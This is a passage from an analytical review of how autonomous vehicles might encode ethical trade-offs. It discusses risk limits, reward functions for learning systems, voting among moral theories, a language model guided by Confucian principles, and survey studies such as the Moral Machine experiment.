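A regulator can still discuss a limit of four injuries per million trips more easily than a penalty of 10 points, and the limit stays the same if an engineer rescales the rewards, because the multiplier adjusts. But the trade-off between time and injuries is now a by-product that nobody has to look at, and it varies from place to place. In a second town where assertive driving saves twice as much time, a limit of four implies a trade-off of 60,000 hours per injury. Equalizing the trade-off across the two towns would save more time for the same number of injuries, as with a fleet that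 slows down on the wrong streets, but residents of the second town would probably object to bearing more of the injuries.

The formula limits only an expected total, so a policy can meet the limit by making a few very dangerous manoeuvres among thousands of safe ones, or by placing all the risk on cyclists. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising, and the AV may learn to stand still, as it does when a collision penalty is too large.

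### Breaking a traffic rule for a good reason

A designer who ranks or limits risks also has to decide when an AV may break the law. Gerdes had become stricter about this by 2023, when he argued in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that an AV should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision, not merely because human drivers do. An AV may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way. But it may not swerve into a law-abiding driver to avoid a cyclist who has ridden into its path, because that driver had no part in creating the danger.

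This standard is clear but seems too narrow. Halder, Christ and Althoff give the example of an AV that deliberately crosses a red light to avoid blocking an emergency vehicle. Few people would want the AV to keep an ambulance waiting, even though it isn't crossing the light to avoid a collision.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, take a broader view of what counts as a good reason. Their framework scores the AV's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three groups. Policymakers want it to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. A score stays at 1 until the AV crosses some threshold and then falls exponentially. If *x* is the distance or time beyond the threshold, in metres or seconds, each part of the score is

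$$R=e^{-0.2x}$$

For policymakers, *x* is the distance the AV has moved over the centre line. The cyclist's score is the product of two parts, one for coming within 8 metres and one for following that closely for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues based these thresholds on studies of drivers and cyclists.

If any score drops below 0.7, the AV makes a new plan. The path planner uses a weighted sum of path length, smoothness, clearance and traffic rules. It normally gives the rules such a large weight that the AV stays in its lane, but during replanning the planner can temporarily lower the rules' weight.

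Suryana and colleagues simulated an AV behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the framework, the AV followed the cyclist all the way, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymakers' score stayed high, but the driver's fell to almost zero and the cyclist's also declined. With the framework, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The AV crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymakers' scores fell during the manoeuvre, but all three scores then returned to 1.

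The framework makes it easy to explain why the AV changed its plan, but it has exchange rates too. All the scores use the same constant, 0.2, and the same cut-off, 0.7, so each triggers a new plan about 1.8 units past its threshold. An extra second of waiting for the driver therefore counts the same as a metre over the centre line or a metre too close to the cyclist, though there is no obvious reason why these should be equal.

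The 0.7 cut-off also works as a warning rather than a real constraint, because almost any overtaking manoeuvre on a narrow road would break it. An AV that passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres, for example, is 6.5 metres inside the 8-metre threshold, which gives a safety score of 0.27. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the framework signals a conflict without resolving it, and that it doesn't capture how drivers judge whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic or poor visibility. They tested it in one scenario, so the 17 seconds saved show that the mechanism works but not that its choices are good.

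Under Gerdes's standard, the AV would have had no excuse for illegally crossing a line, because following the cyclist was slow but didn't make a collision unavoidable. Many human drivers would have passed, and the cyclist might have preferred not to have a car behind. But the driver's impatience triggered the manoeuvre. If Suryana and colleagues had assumed that drivers tolerate 30 seconds behind a cyclist instead of 10, the driver's score would have stayed above 0.7 until almost the end of the trip.

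## Moral theories written as rewards for a learning system

A system trained by reinforcement learning uses its reward function only during training, unlike a planner that ranks duties or caps risks, which applies its rules each time it chooses a trajectory. After training, a neural network turns each description of the road into an action, so a moral principle affects the driving only as far as the network has learned it. If the training traffic contains few near-collisions, a penalty for endangering cyclists rarely applies, and the network learns little from it.

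Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that an action that immediately loses points, such as slowing down early for a crossing, can still be right if the best policy includes it. Under their proposed test, a trained system's behaviour counts as moral if some reward function represents morality separately from the system's other goals and the policy scores as high as possible on that function.

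Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to a version of Pac-Man in which researchers trained the player not to eat ghosts. The supposedly ethical rewards also covered ordinary parts of the game, such as eating dots, so they see no basis for calling the result moral. The test is strict but useful for AVs. If rewards for ethics, progress and comfort are added together, nobody can tell whether a car waited at a crossing because of the risk to the pedestrian or the jolt to its passenger.

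### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, built a component that takes over from the normal driving software when braking can't prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers describing the scene, including the AV's speed and the number of pedestrians in each possible path, and it can hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. Its reward has three parts:

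$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{explicit}}$$

The first part covers basic safety. The second comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour human judges would prefer. The third is a moral theory written as a formula. Its switch, λ, can be 0 or 1 and defaults to 0.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote two versions of the explicit part. The utilitarian version deducts points in proportion to the number of pedestrians hit. The version they call Kantian deducts 100 points if the AV swerves and hits anyone, and otherwise deducts nothing. They chose 100 so that no achievable reward could outweigh it. The learned part, for example, can never contribute more than 2.1 points. An AV following the Kantian rule would therefore drive into 20 people ahead rather than swerve into one person on the left. It would lose the same 100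 points for swerving into one person as for swerving into ten.

The label is questionable. Kant objected to using people merely as a means, but an AV that swerves away from 20 people and hits one isn't using that person to save them, since the 20 would be just as safe if its new path were empty. The formula is closer to a ban on redirecting harm, which suits a bystander at a railway switch better than a car, because a car that holds its course still hits the people in front of it.

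To train the reward model, human judges looked at pairs of possible trajectories and picked the more ethical one in each pair. The model gives each trajectory a score, *R*, and predicts that a judge will prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73 percent, and a two-point gap gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the judges' choices. The size of a gap therefore depends on how consistently people choose, not on how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would rather scratch a parked car than dent it, so that choice could produce a larger gap than a decision between two lives on which judges are split. A system that uses the scores as rewards would then treat the choice about the car as the more important one.

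The experiment used 200 written scenarios. For each one, a rulebook gave the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, holding course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Mbrice and colleagues trained the system on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. With human feedback, it chose the rulebook's action in 17 of the 40 tests (42.5 percent). When they removed the human feedback and trained it directly on the reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent.

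Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the judges had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the system had faithfully learned ethics "as humans live it". Two judges, both from a college population, are weak evidence for this. The results fit overfitting better, and they themselves report that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the judges' choices. The trained system never swerved left, although always doing so would have given the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios without any learning. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor reluctance to intervene would make people favour swerving right over swerving left. The rule for minimising casualties also counted only pedestrians, so an AV that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians would often have followed the rule.

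The two percentages are not quite comparable either, because one is a test result at the end of training and the other is a peak. The peak of 90.3 percent must come from some other measurement, since on 40 scenarios 36 correct answers give 90 percent and 37 give 92.5. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the human feedback caused the worse result. It is less surprising that a system rewarded for minimising casualties learned to do so.

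The Kantian condition provides no evidence about learning ethics, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. Their rulebook made holding course the correct Kantian answer in all 200 scenarios, so a system could answer every one correctly without using its sensors. They used this condition only to check that the training worked. The rulebook is even stricter than the 100-point penalty, which allows the AV to swerve into an empty lane.

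Every scenario also ends after one choice, so the Ethical Decision Head can't learn to slow down earlier and avoid the emergency. Learning to do this would be one of the main advantages of training a policy over many steps.

### EthicAR and rare dangerous events

Li and Okhrin's EthicAR makes long sequences of decisions. Its neural network chooses a target speed, a position across the road and how long to take to get there, up to two seconds. A conventional controller then steers the car along a smooth path to that target. The network has a memory, so it can account for how nearby road users have been moving.

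The reward covers speed, progress, comfort and how the trip ends. Ethical risk is a separate cost that combines the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, and training must keep its expected total below a limit. This is better by Knoks and Slavkovik's test than the single sum in the Ethical Decision Head, because a designer can see how much ethical risk a policy creates separately from how well it drives.

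The ethical cost was close to zero at almost every moment of training, with occasional spikes. Many learning systems store their past experience and learn from random samples of it, which would contain few of these spikes. EthicAR instead replays an experience more often if the network predicted its results badly. The priority of experience *i* is

$$p_i = w_r\,|\delta_{r,i}| + w_c\,|\delta_{c,i}|$$

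where δ<sub>r</sub> is the error in the predicted reward and δ<sub>c</sub> the error in the predicted ethical cost. The weights shift towards whichever error is larger, up to a ratio of five to one. If the network expects no danger and then nearly hits a cyclist, the cost error is large, and the near miss returns many times during training.

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk scores under the strictest limit they tried, 0.6. The systems in the first and last rows had no such limit.

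| Training | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, counting only the AV's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Everyone's risk, without the extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Everyone's risk, without memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Everyone's risk, as a penalty inside the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |

The training method affected the risk to others more than the moral principle did. With the extra replay, that risk was 0.071 for the ethical version of EthicAR and 0.099 for the selfish version, which counted only its own risk. Without the replay, it was 0.165 for the ethical version and 0.154 for the selfish one. A designer who chose an excellent principle but a mediocre training method could therefore produce a more dangerous car than a designer who cared only about the passengers.

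Li and Okhrin emphasise that counting everyone's risk also made the AV safer. This held for two of the three limits, but under the loosest, the AV faced less risk with the selfish version (0.025 against 0.031). The limits may also explain the result. The ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has only one, so the same limit of 0.6 is probably harder for the ethical version to meet. The ethical version may have been safer for everybody because it had to drive more cautiously, not because it considered other people.

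The risk scores are not literal chances of injury. EthicAR sets the probability of a collision to zero unless the AV's outline would overlap the other road user's outline at their most likely position. Missing a cyclist's predicted position by ten centimetres therefore scores the same as missing it by three metres. If the outlines do overlap, the probability is

$$P=e^{-D^2/2}$$

where *D* is the distance between the two positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. This gives 1 whenever the AV's planned position matches the predicted one exactly, however uncertain the prediction is. The scores may be good enough to rank policies, but a regulator couldn't compare them with injury rates.

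In one recorded scene, an AV follows a cyclist along a two-lane road with a queue of traffic in the opposite lane. The versions without the extra replay, without memory and without a risk term all tried to overtake in a small gap. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, which Li and Okhrin describe as socially acceptable and ethically aligned. Under the framework of Suryana and colleagues, an impatient driver's low score can trigger a new plan, so the same delay would eventually have led the AV to reconsider. The recorded scene can't show which approach is right about how long a passenger should wait.

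EthicAR's reward for the end of a trip also contains trade-offs that Li and Okhrin don't defend:

| How the trip ends | Points |
|---|---|
| Arriving | +25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −10 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |

The reward deducts as many points for driving onto an empty verge as for hitting a pedestrian, and fewer for hitting an occupied car. Speed makes no difference, so a nudge and a fatal impact both lose 15 points. On these points alone, a car that hit a pedestrian on six trips out of ten would still score higher than one that stayed parked. The limit on ethical risk ought to rule out such driving, but it applies to an expected total, so these four numbers still help to decide what the car does within that limit. Ethics is therefore only partly separated from the reward.

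### When the theories disagree

The designers of these systems had to choose their moral theories before training began. An alternative is to admit uncertainty about which theory is right. Philosophers have written about moral uncertainty, including in the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. The central idea is to give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. For a public system, the credence could instead be the share of people who accept the theory.

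Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning while working at Uber. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds the results:

$$R=\sum_i C_i\,W_i$$

Here *C* is the credence in theory *i*, and *W* is the score that theory gives to an action and its outcome. Different theories' scores have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman compare this to measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", which gives the second a million times too much influence.

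Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist shows how this can change a decision. Suppose a crowd of five will die unless the AV accelerates into the motorcyclist instead of braking. Under a utilitarian theory, all deaths count, while under a duty-based theory, only deaths the AV actively causes count. Each theory has a credence of 0.5.

| | Brake | Accelerate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −5 | −1 | |
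| Duty-based score | 0 | −1 | |
| Combined score | −2.5 | −1 | Accelerate |
| Duty-based score multiplied by 10 | 0 | −10 | |
| New combined score | −2.5 | −5.5 | Brake |

Multiplying the duty-based scores by 10 doesn't change what that theory recommends, because braking still scores better than killing on the theory's only scale. But it reverses the AV's choice, as would any factor above 4. Nothing in the duty-based theory determines the correct factor, because the theory doesn't define how the wrongs it covers compare with the deaths that the utilitarian theory counts. A credence of 0.5 in each theory therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the factor.

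### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores use. They call this "proportional say" and tried two ways of achieving it.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. All the programs get the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions during an episode, and each program's votes are scaled by the credence in its theory. The programs train against each other towards a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own votes.

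Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on a small grid with a runaway trolley. In a single decision, each program used its entire budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won whether two or ten people were on the track. When an episode contained two decisions with unknown stakes, the programs learned to hold back some of their budget, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

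Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In another test, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley into two people, or push a large man in front of it. Doing nothing was best under the duty-based theory, and pushing was best under the utilitarian one. Diverting the trolley was a tolerable second choice under both, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from a few training artefacts.

Variance voting removes the tactics and rescales the scores directly. For each theory, it measures how much the scores of the available actions usually differ from their average, and divides by that spread:

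$$\text{vote}_i(a)=C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

*Q* is the theory's score for action *a*, including the action's later consequences, μ is the theory's average score for the actions available now, and σ is the typical spread of the theory's scores across all the situations in training. Multiplying every score in a theory by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the vote stays the same.

Suppose half of the training emergencies have five people in the crowd and half have two. The utilitarian scores then have a typical spread of 1.46 and the duty-based scores a spread of 0.5. After rescaling, the theories prefer their favourite actions by these amounts:

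| Crowd | Utilitarian preference for accelerating | Duty-based preference for braking | Choice at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 2.74 | 2 | Accelerate |
| 2 people | 0.69 | 2 | Brake |

The number of lives that must be at stake before the AV kills the motorcyclist depends on the emergencies in the training set, because they determine the spread. If a third kind, with 50 people in the crowd, becomes as common as the other two, the utilitarian spread rises to 14.2. The preference for saving five people then falls to 0.28, and the AV brakes and lets them die, even though their emergency is unchanged. A company could therefore alter its cars' ethics by adding scenes to the training set, probably without noticing.

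Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar problem when they gave the agent an extra option, triggering a "doomsday" that would harm a great many people. This was never the best choice under either theory, but adding it increased the utilitarian spread more than the duty-based spread. As a result, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every deterministic voting rule breaks at least one of three conditions: no single voter dictates the result, an option never wins if every voter prefers another, and adding a losing option never changes the winner. Variance voting breaks the third condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting breaks the second, in which case an AV could take an action that is wrong under every theory it uses.

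Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rescaling by variance can also lead to a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. This matters for driving because it involves long series of choices. Suppose an AV gives three theories equal credence and makes three decisions. In each decision, a manoeuvre gains 1 point under two theories and loses 3 under the other, which is a different theory each time. If the AV rescales the scores separately for each decision, a small preference counts as much as a strong one, so the AV chooses the manoeuvre that two of the three theories favour. After three decisions, the result is a net loss of 1 point under every theory.

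Ecoffet and Lehman's version should avoid this because it uses one typical spread for all decisions. In the example, a loss of 3 would then outweigh two gains of 1, and the AV would refuse each manoeuvre. But that typical spread is also why the training set's composition matters so much.

### The voting rules in an AV study

Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared Nash voting and variance voting for AVs. Under Nash voting, the system did not distinguish between different numbers of people in danger. Under variance voting, it did. The researchers recommend variance voting for both single decisions and sequences of decisions, and Nash voting only for sequences.

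They also added a theory of justice, which considers whether people are crossing legally. Its penalties include 1 point each for harm from diverting the vehicle, harming a human and harming someone who is crossing legally. If these add up, as the formula implies, diverting the vehicle into a jaywalker loses 2 points and diverting it into someone crossing legally loses 3. This has the same effect as a responsibility discount of one third, although nobody deliberately chose that figure. The researchers give a short reason for each kind of penalty, such as a right to life, but these reasons don't justify making the penalties equal.

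The study is weak evidence about cars because its vehicle is still a trolley on a grid, which never brakes, and every outcome is certain. Its scenarios are Ecoffet and Lehman's, with illegal crossers and animals added. The study supports the earlier finding that Nash voting handles single decisions badly, but it doesn't test either rule on the small, uncertain risks of ordinary traffic.

### Credences that depend on the situation

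Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credences used to weight each moral theory's vote should change with the circumstances. A theory that judges actions by their consequences needs good predictions, so it should count for less when the system has little time or information.

Szabo and Modgil give the example of an AV in a narrow tunnel that can hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. People in a survey favour swerving. On the road, the tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the AV to scrape along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Killing the passenger may still be the best option for a utilitarian, but Szabo and Modgil think it goes beyond what morality requires once this alternative exists, so the utilitarian view of that action should get less credence. This is a good warning against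 applying survey answers to situations the survey left out.

Their method multiplies a theory's credence by a factor between 0 and 1 for each relevant circumstance, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. It does this separately for each action, so it can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. For example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. One theory scores these options 1 and 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin. After adjustment, the theories' credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient.

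Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the reversal, and therefore the robot's choice, depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a different procedure, hypothetical retrospection, which comes from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. It judges a decision by whether it would still seem defensible after each possible outcome. This resembles how people examine a driver's decision after a crash. Kolker and colleagues tried it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, a decision that allows more time for reflection than a car has when a cyclist swerves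 into the road.

### Giving a language model principles

A large language model can be given moral principles in words, without anyone turning them into numbers. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese philosophy in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. They used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then narrowed the 40 candidates by hand to ten principles: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness.

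A principle like benevolence doesn't specify when a car should change lanes, so Bi and colleagues also built a library of 135 simulated highway situations. For each one, a language model picked the relevant principles, reasoned about them and chose an action. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected the results. When the system drives, it finds the three stored situations in which the vehicles' positions and speeds are most similar to the current ones. The language model reads these before choosing to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

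The researchers tested the system, CPW-Drive, in 200 simulated runs at each of three traffic levels. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The speed score reaches 10 if the car keeps up with the traffic around it.

| Guidance | Success, light traffic | Success, medium traffic | Success, dense traffic | Speed score, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian principles and cases | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 8.5 |
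| The same situations without principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 9.1 |
| General safety rules and cases | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 8.8 |
| Instructions to drive cautiously | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% | 6.2 |
| No stored cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 8.5 |

The best rival system from earlier research succeeded in 85.0, 63.5 and 47.0 percent of runs. The fairest comparison is with runs of the same situations without principles, which the Confucian version beat by 5 to 9 percentage points. The principles seem to help, though the gain in dense traffic is so small that it could be due to chance. Caution alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the cautious version drove much more slowly and still crashed more often in heavier traffic.

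In dense traffic, the car crashed more often with cases based on ordinary safety rules than with no cases. Good safety advice should not cause more crashes, so the wording or quality of the cases may matter more than the philosophy behind them. A fairer test would have several people write cases for each approach.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ethical trade-offs between people. The simulated highway has no pedestrians or cyclists, and success means avoiding any collision, regardless of who might be hurt. The car crashed in 28 percent of short runs, which is too often for use on a real street.

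Stating principles in words avoids the problem of units, but the system still trades speed against safety at some rate. In medium traffic, the principles lowered the speed score by about 8 percent and raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, a trade no one had written down. An engineer can read the language model's stated reasons, but has to observe hundreds of runs to find out how much speed it gives up for safety. Changing that balance would mean rewriting cases and testing again, whereas a planner's designer can change a weight.

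### Whether a machine can make moral judgements

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, reject the idea that any such system makes moral decisions. They argue that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Labelling an image "cat" gives a machine no knowledge of real cats, and the same is true of a variable labelled "dignity". Human moral deliberation draws on history, education and a conception of a good life, which they think numbers can't capture. They conclude that programming Kant's or Mill's theory into a vehicle doesn't make it a Kantian or utilitarian driver.

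Evans and colleagues still think machines need moral limits, and explain why with an imaginary coffee machine that decides whom to serve. It gives coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people watching it can reasonably call the result discrimination. Its designers must therefore constrain what it does, without pretending that it understands the constraint. Evans and colleagues call the goal a "minimally-harming machine".

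The objection works well against some of the language in this field. Calling the Ethical Decision Head's tendency to hold course Kantian reasoning is misleading, because a car with no sensors could produce the same output. It is more debatable whether the objection applies equally to a language model that generates text about benevolence before changing lanes, since critics and defenders disagree about what would count as understanding.

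Knoks and Slavkovik avoid much of this dispute by using "moral agent" in a thin sense, for any system whose actions can cause moral good or evil. But they share the worry about justification. Someone who serves a vegan lunch can explain that it seemed right, and the guests may well accept that. They would expect more from a machine, and they would learn almost nothing from "it maximized the reward." Knoks and Slavkovik also note that moral reasons, such as a promise or a danger to a child, come in different kinds and may matter more in one situation than another. A single reward number doesn't show which reasons produced it.

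Giving up the idea of a moral machine doesn't make choosing the weights easier. Evans and colleagues believe that an AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety in normal driving, and that claims compete only in abnormal or risky situations. An AV between a truck and a cyclist is a counterexample, because any position in the lane divides some risk between them. For the situations where they agree that claims compete, Evans and colleagues return to their Ethical Valence Theory, in which people must first rank road users by how much protection they should get, even though the car doesn't need to understand the ranking.

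## Taking the weights from public and expert judgement

Ethical Valence Theory needs people to rank road users, and the other methods need weights, limits or credences. Surveys are the obvious source. The Ethical Decision Head learned its preferences from only two judges, whereas a survey can reach millions of people. But a survey for a planner also has to measure how much of one good people would give up for another, and the answer is not much use if it changes whenever researchers rephrase the question.

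### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported results from a website where visitors decided whom an AV should kill. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw an AV in an unavoidable accident, such as one caused by brake failure. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had between one and five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six differences twice each: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The software also varied which group would die if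 the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so an ordinary survey would have been far too small.

For each trait, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters who didn't, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the difference was

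$$P(\text{spare}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spare}\mid\text{old})=0.49$$

When the choice was between young and old characters, visitors spared the young about three quarters of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people crossing legally. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Nearly half a million visitors gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and none of these split them into groups with opposite preferences.

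An effect of 0.49 is the difference between two frequencies in the website's particular mix of dilemmas. It can't serve as a weight because it doesn't measure how many old people the average visitor would let die to save one child. To find that out, researchers would have to set one child against two, three and four old people and see at what number most visitors chose to save the old people instead.

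Awad and colleagues also sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences.

| Cluster | Members include | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Closer to the overall pattern on most traits |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
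| Southern | Latin America, France and French territories | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

Spain is in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern one, so a car that used the local cluster's weights would give more weight to sparing women after crossing from Spain into France.

People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more. This last result is a good reason not to base policy directly on preferences, since a weight based on those answers would build existing inequality into the rules that vehicles follow.

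In the dilemmas, the AV also identified everyone with certainty, and anyone it hit was certain to die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. A camera can't detect social status and can only estimate age. Leaving out probabilities matters even more, because an AV mostly chooses between small risks. The visitors were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues think they resemble people who are online and interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word.

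### Adding an option to treat people equally

Visitors who thought an AV should ignore age had no option to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether the lack of such an option had created the preferences for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how to program AVs. About half had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

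The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7 percent saving women. When people could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 percent did, and about 80 percent chose equal treatment for age. In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two AVs they would allow on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also used age, sex and status. Most people (89.9 percent) chose the first.

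Bigman and Gray illustrate the problem by imagining that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted to share the road with cars that acted on it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded in *Reply to* that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore sex. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who did. This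 gives some support to a responsibility discount but doesn't establish whether it should be 0.2 or 0.8.

The response also included unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after their 13 dilemmas, one for each trait, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where people had favoured the executive over the homeless person in the dilemmas but set the slider to treat them equally.

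The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one started near the position the software had estimated from the visitor's own choices. Someone who barely moved a slider would seem to confirm the estimate. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved, which helps, but the starting position can still influence someone who moves the slider.

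On age, one method finds a strong preference for saving the young, while another finds that four people in five want no preference. Awad and colleagues accept that people's views may be fragmented and inconsistent, in which case even a better survey would not find a settled preference. They argued that a government which refuses to favour children should be ready to explain why when an AV kills one, but they did not claim that governments must follow the majority. This is sensible advice about public anger, but it is not a reason to give children's lives more weight.

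### Buyers, passengers and pedestrians

In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described a "social dilemma" of autonomous vehicles. In Krügel and Uhl's summary, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car for themselves that would protect them no matter what. The same people therefore implied roughly equal weights for passengers and strangers when asked what is right, but an enormous weight for passengers when asked what they would buy.

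A person's imagined position on the road matters in much the same way. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) showed German participants simple sketches of an AV that had to hit either an obstacle, killing its passengers, or whoever was on the road. They randomly assigned each person to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In two experiments with 690 people, the AV carried one passenger and faced one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In two more, with 700 people, it carried one to ten passengers and faced a single pedestrian.

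In all four experiments, people answering as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those answering as passengers were the least willing. Larger numbers narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't remove it. Most of those answering as passengers would still give up their own life for two or more pedestrians. Observers tended to side with the larger group. Their answers didn't differ significantly from the pedestrians' when there were five or ten pedestrians on the road, or from the passengers' in one experiment with several people in the car.

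Participants might have said they were willing to die for others in order to look good. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment, using a technique that hides each person's answer. Participants consider a sensitive statement alongside one whose frequency is known, such as being born in November or December, and report only whether they agree with exactly one of them. Researchers can then estimate how common the sensitive answer is in the group. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their selflessness. This makes it more likely that the answers were sincere, but they are still not a reliable guide to what the same people would do when buying a car.

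A designer who takes weights from such a survey therefore has to decide which position respondents should imagine themselves in. The observer's position seems the fairest, but many people are rarely passengers or rarely on foot, and they may reasonably not want to answer as if they could be anyone involved.

de Melo and colleagues came closer to measuring an exchange rate. In another version of their tunnel dilemma, 111 people chose, for each of five levels of risk to the driver, how high the risk to the five pedestrians had to be before the car swerved into the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk, but always stayed below it.

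If *d* is the driver's risk of serious injury and *t* is the threshold for each pedestrian, the driver counts for

$$\frac{5t}{d}$$

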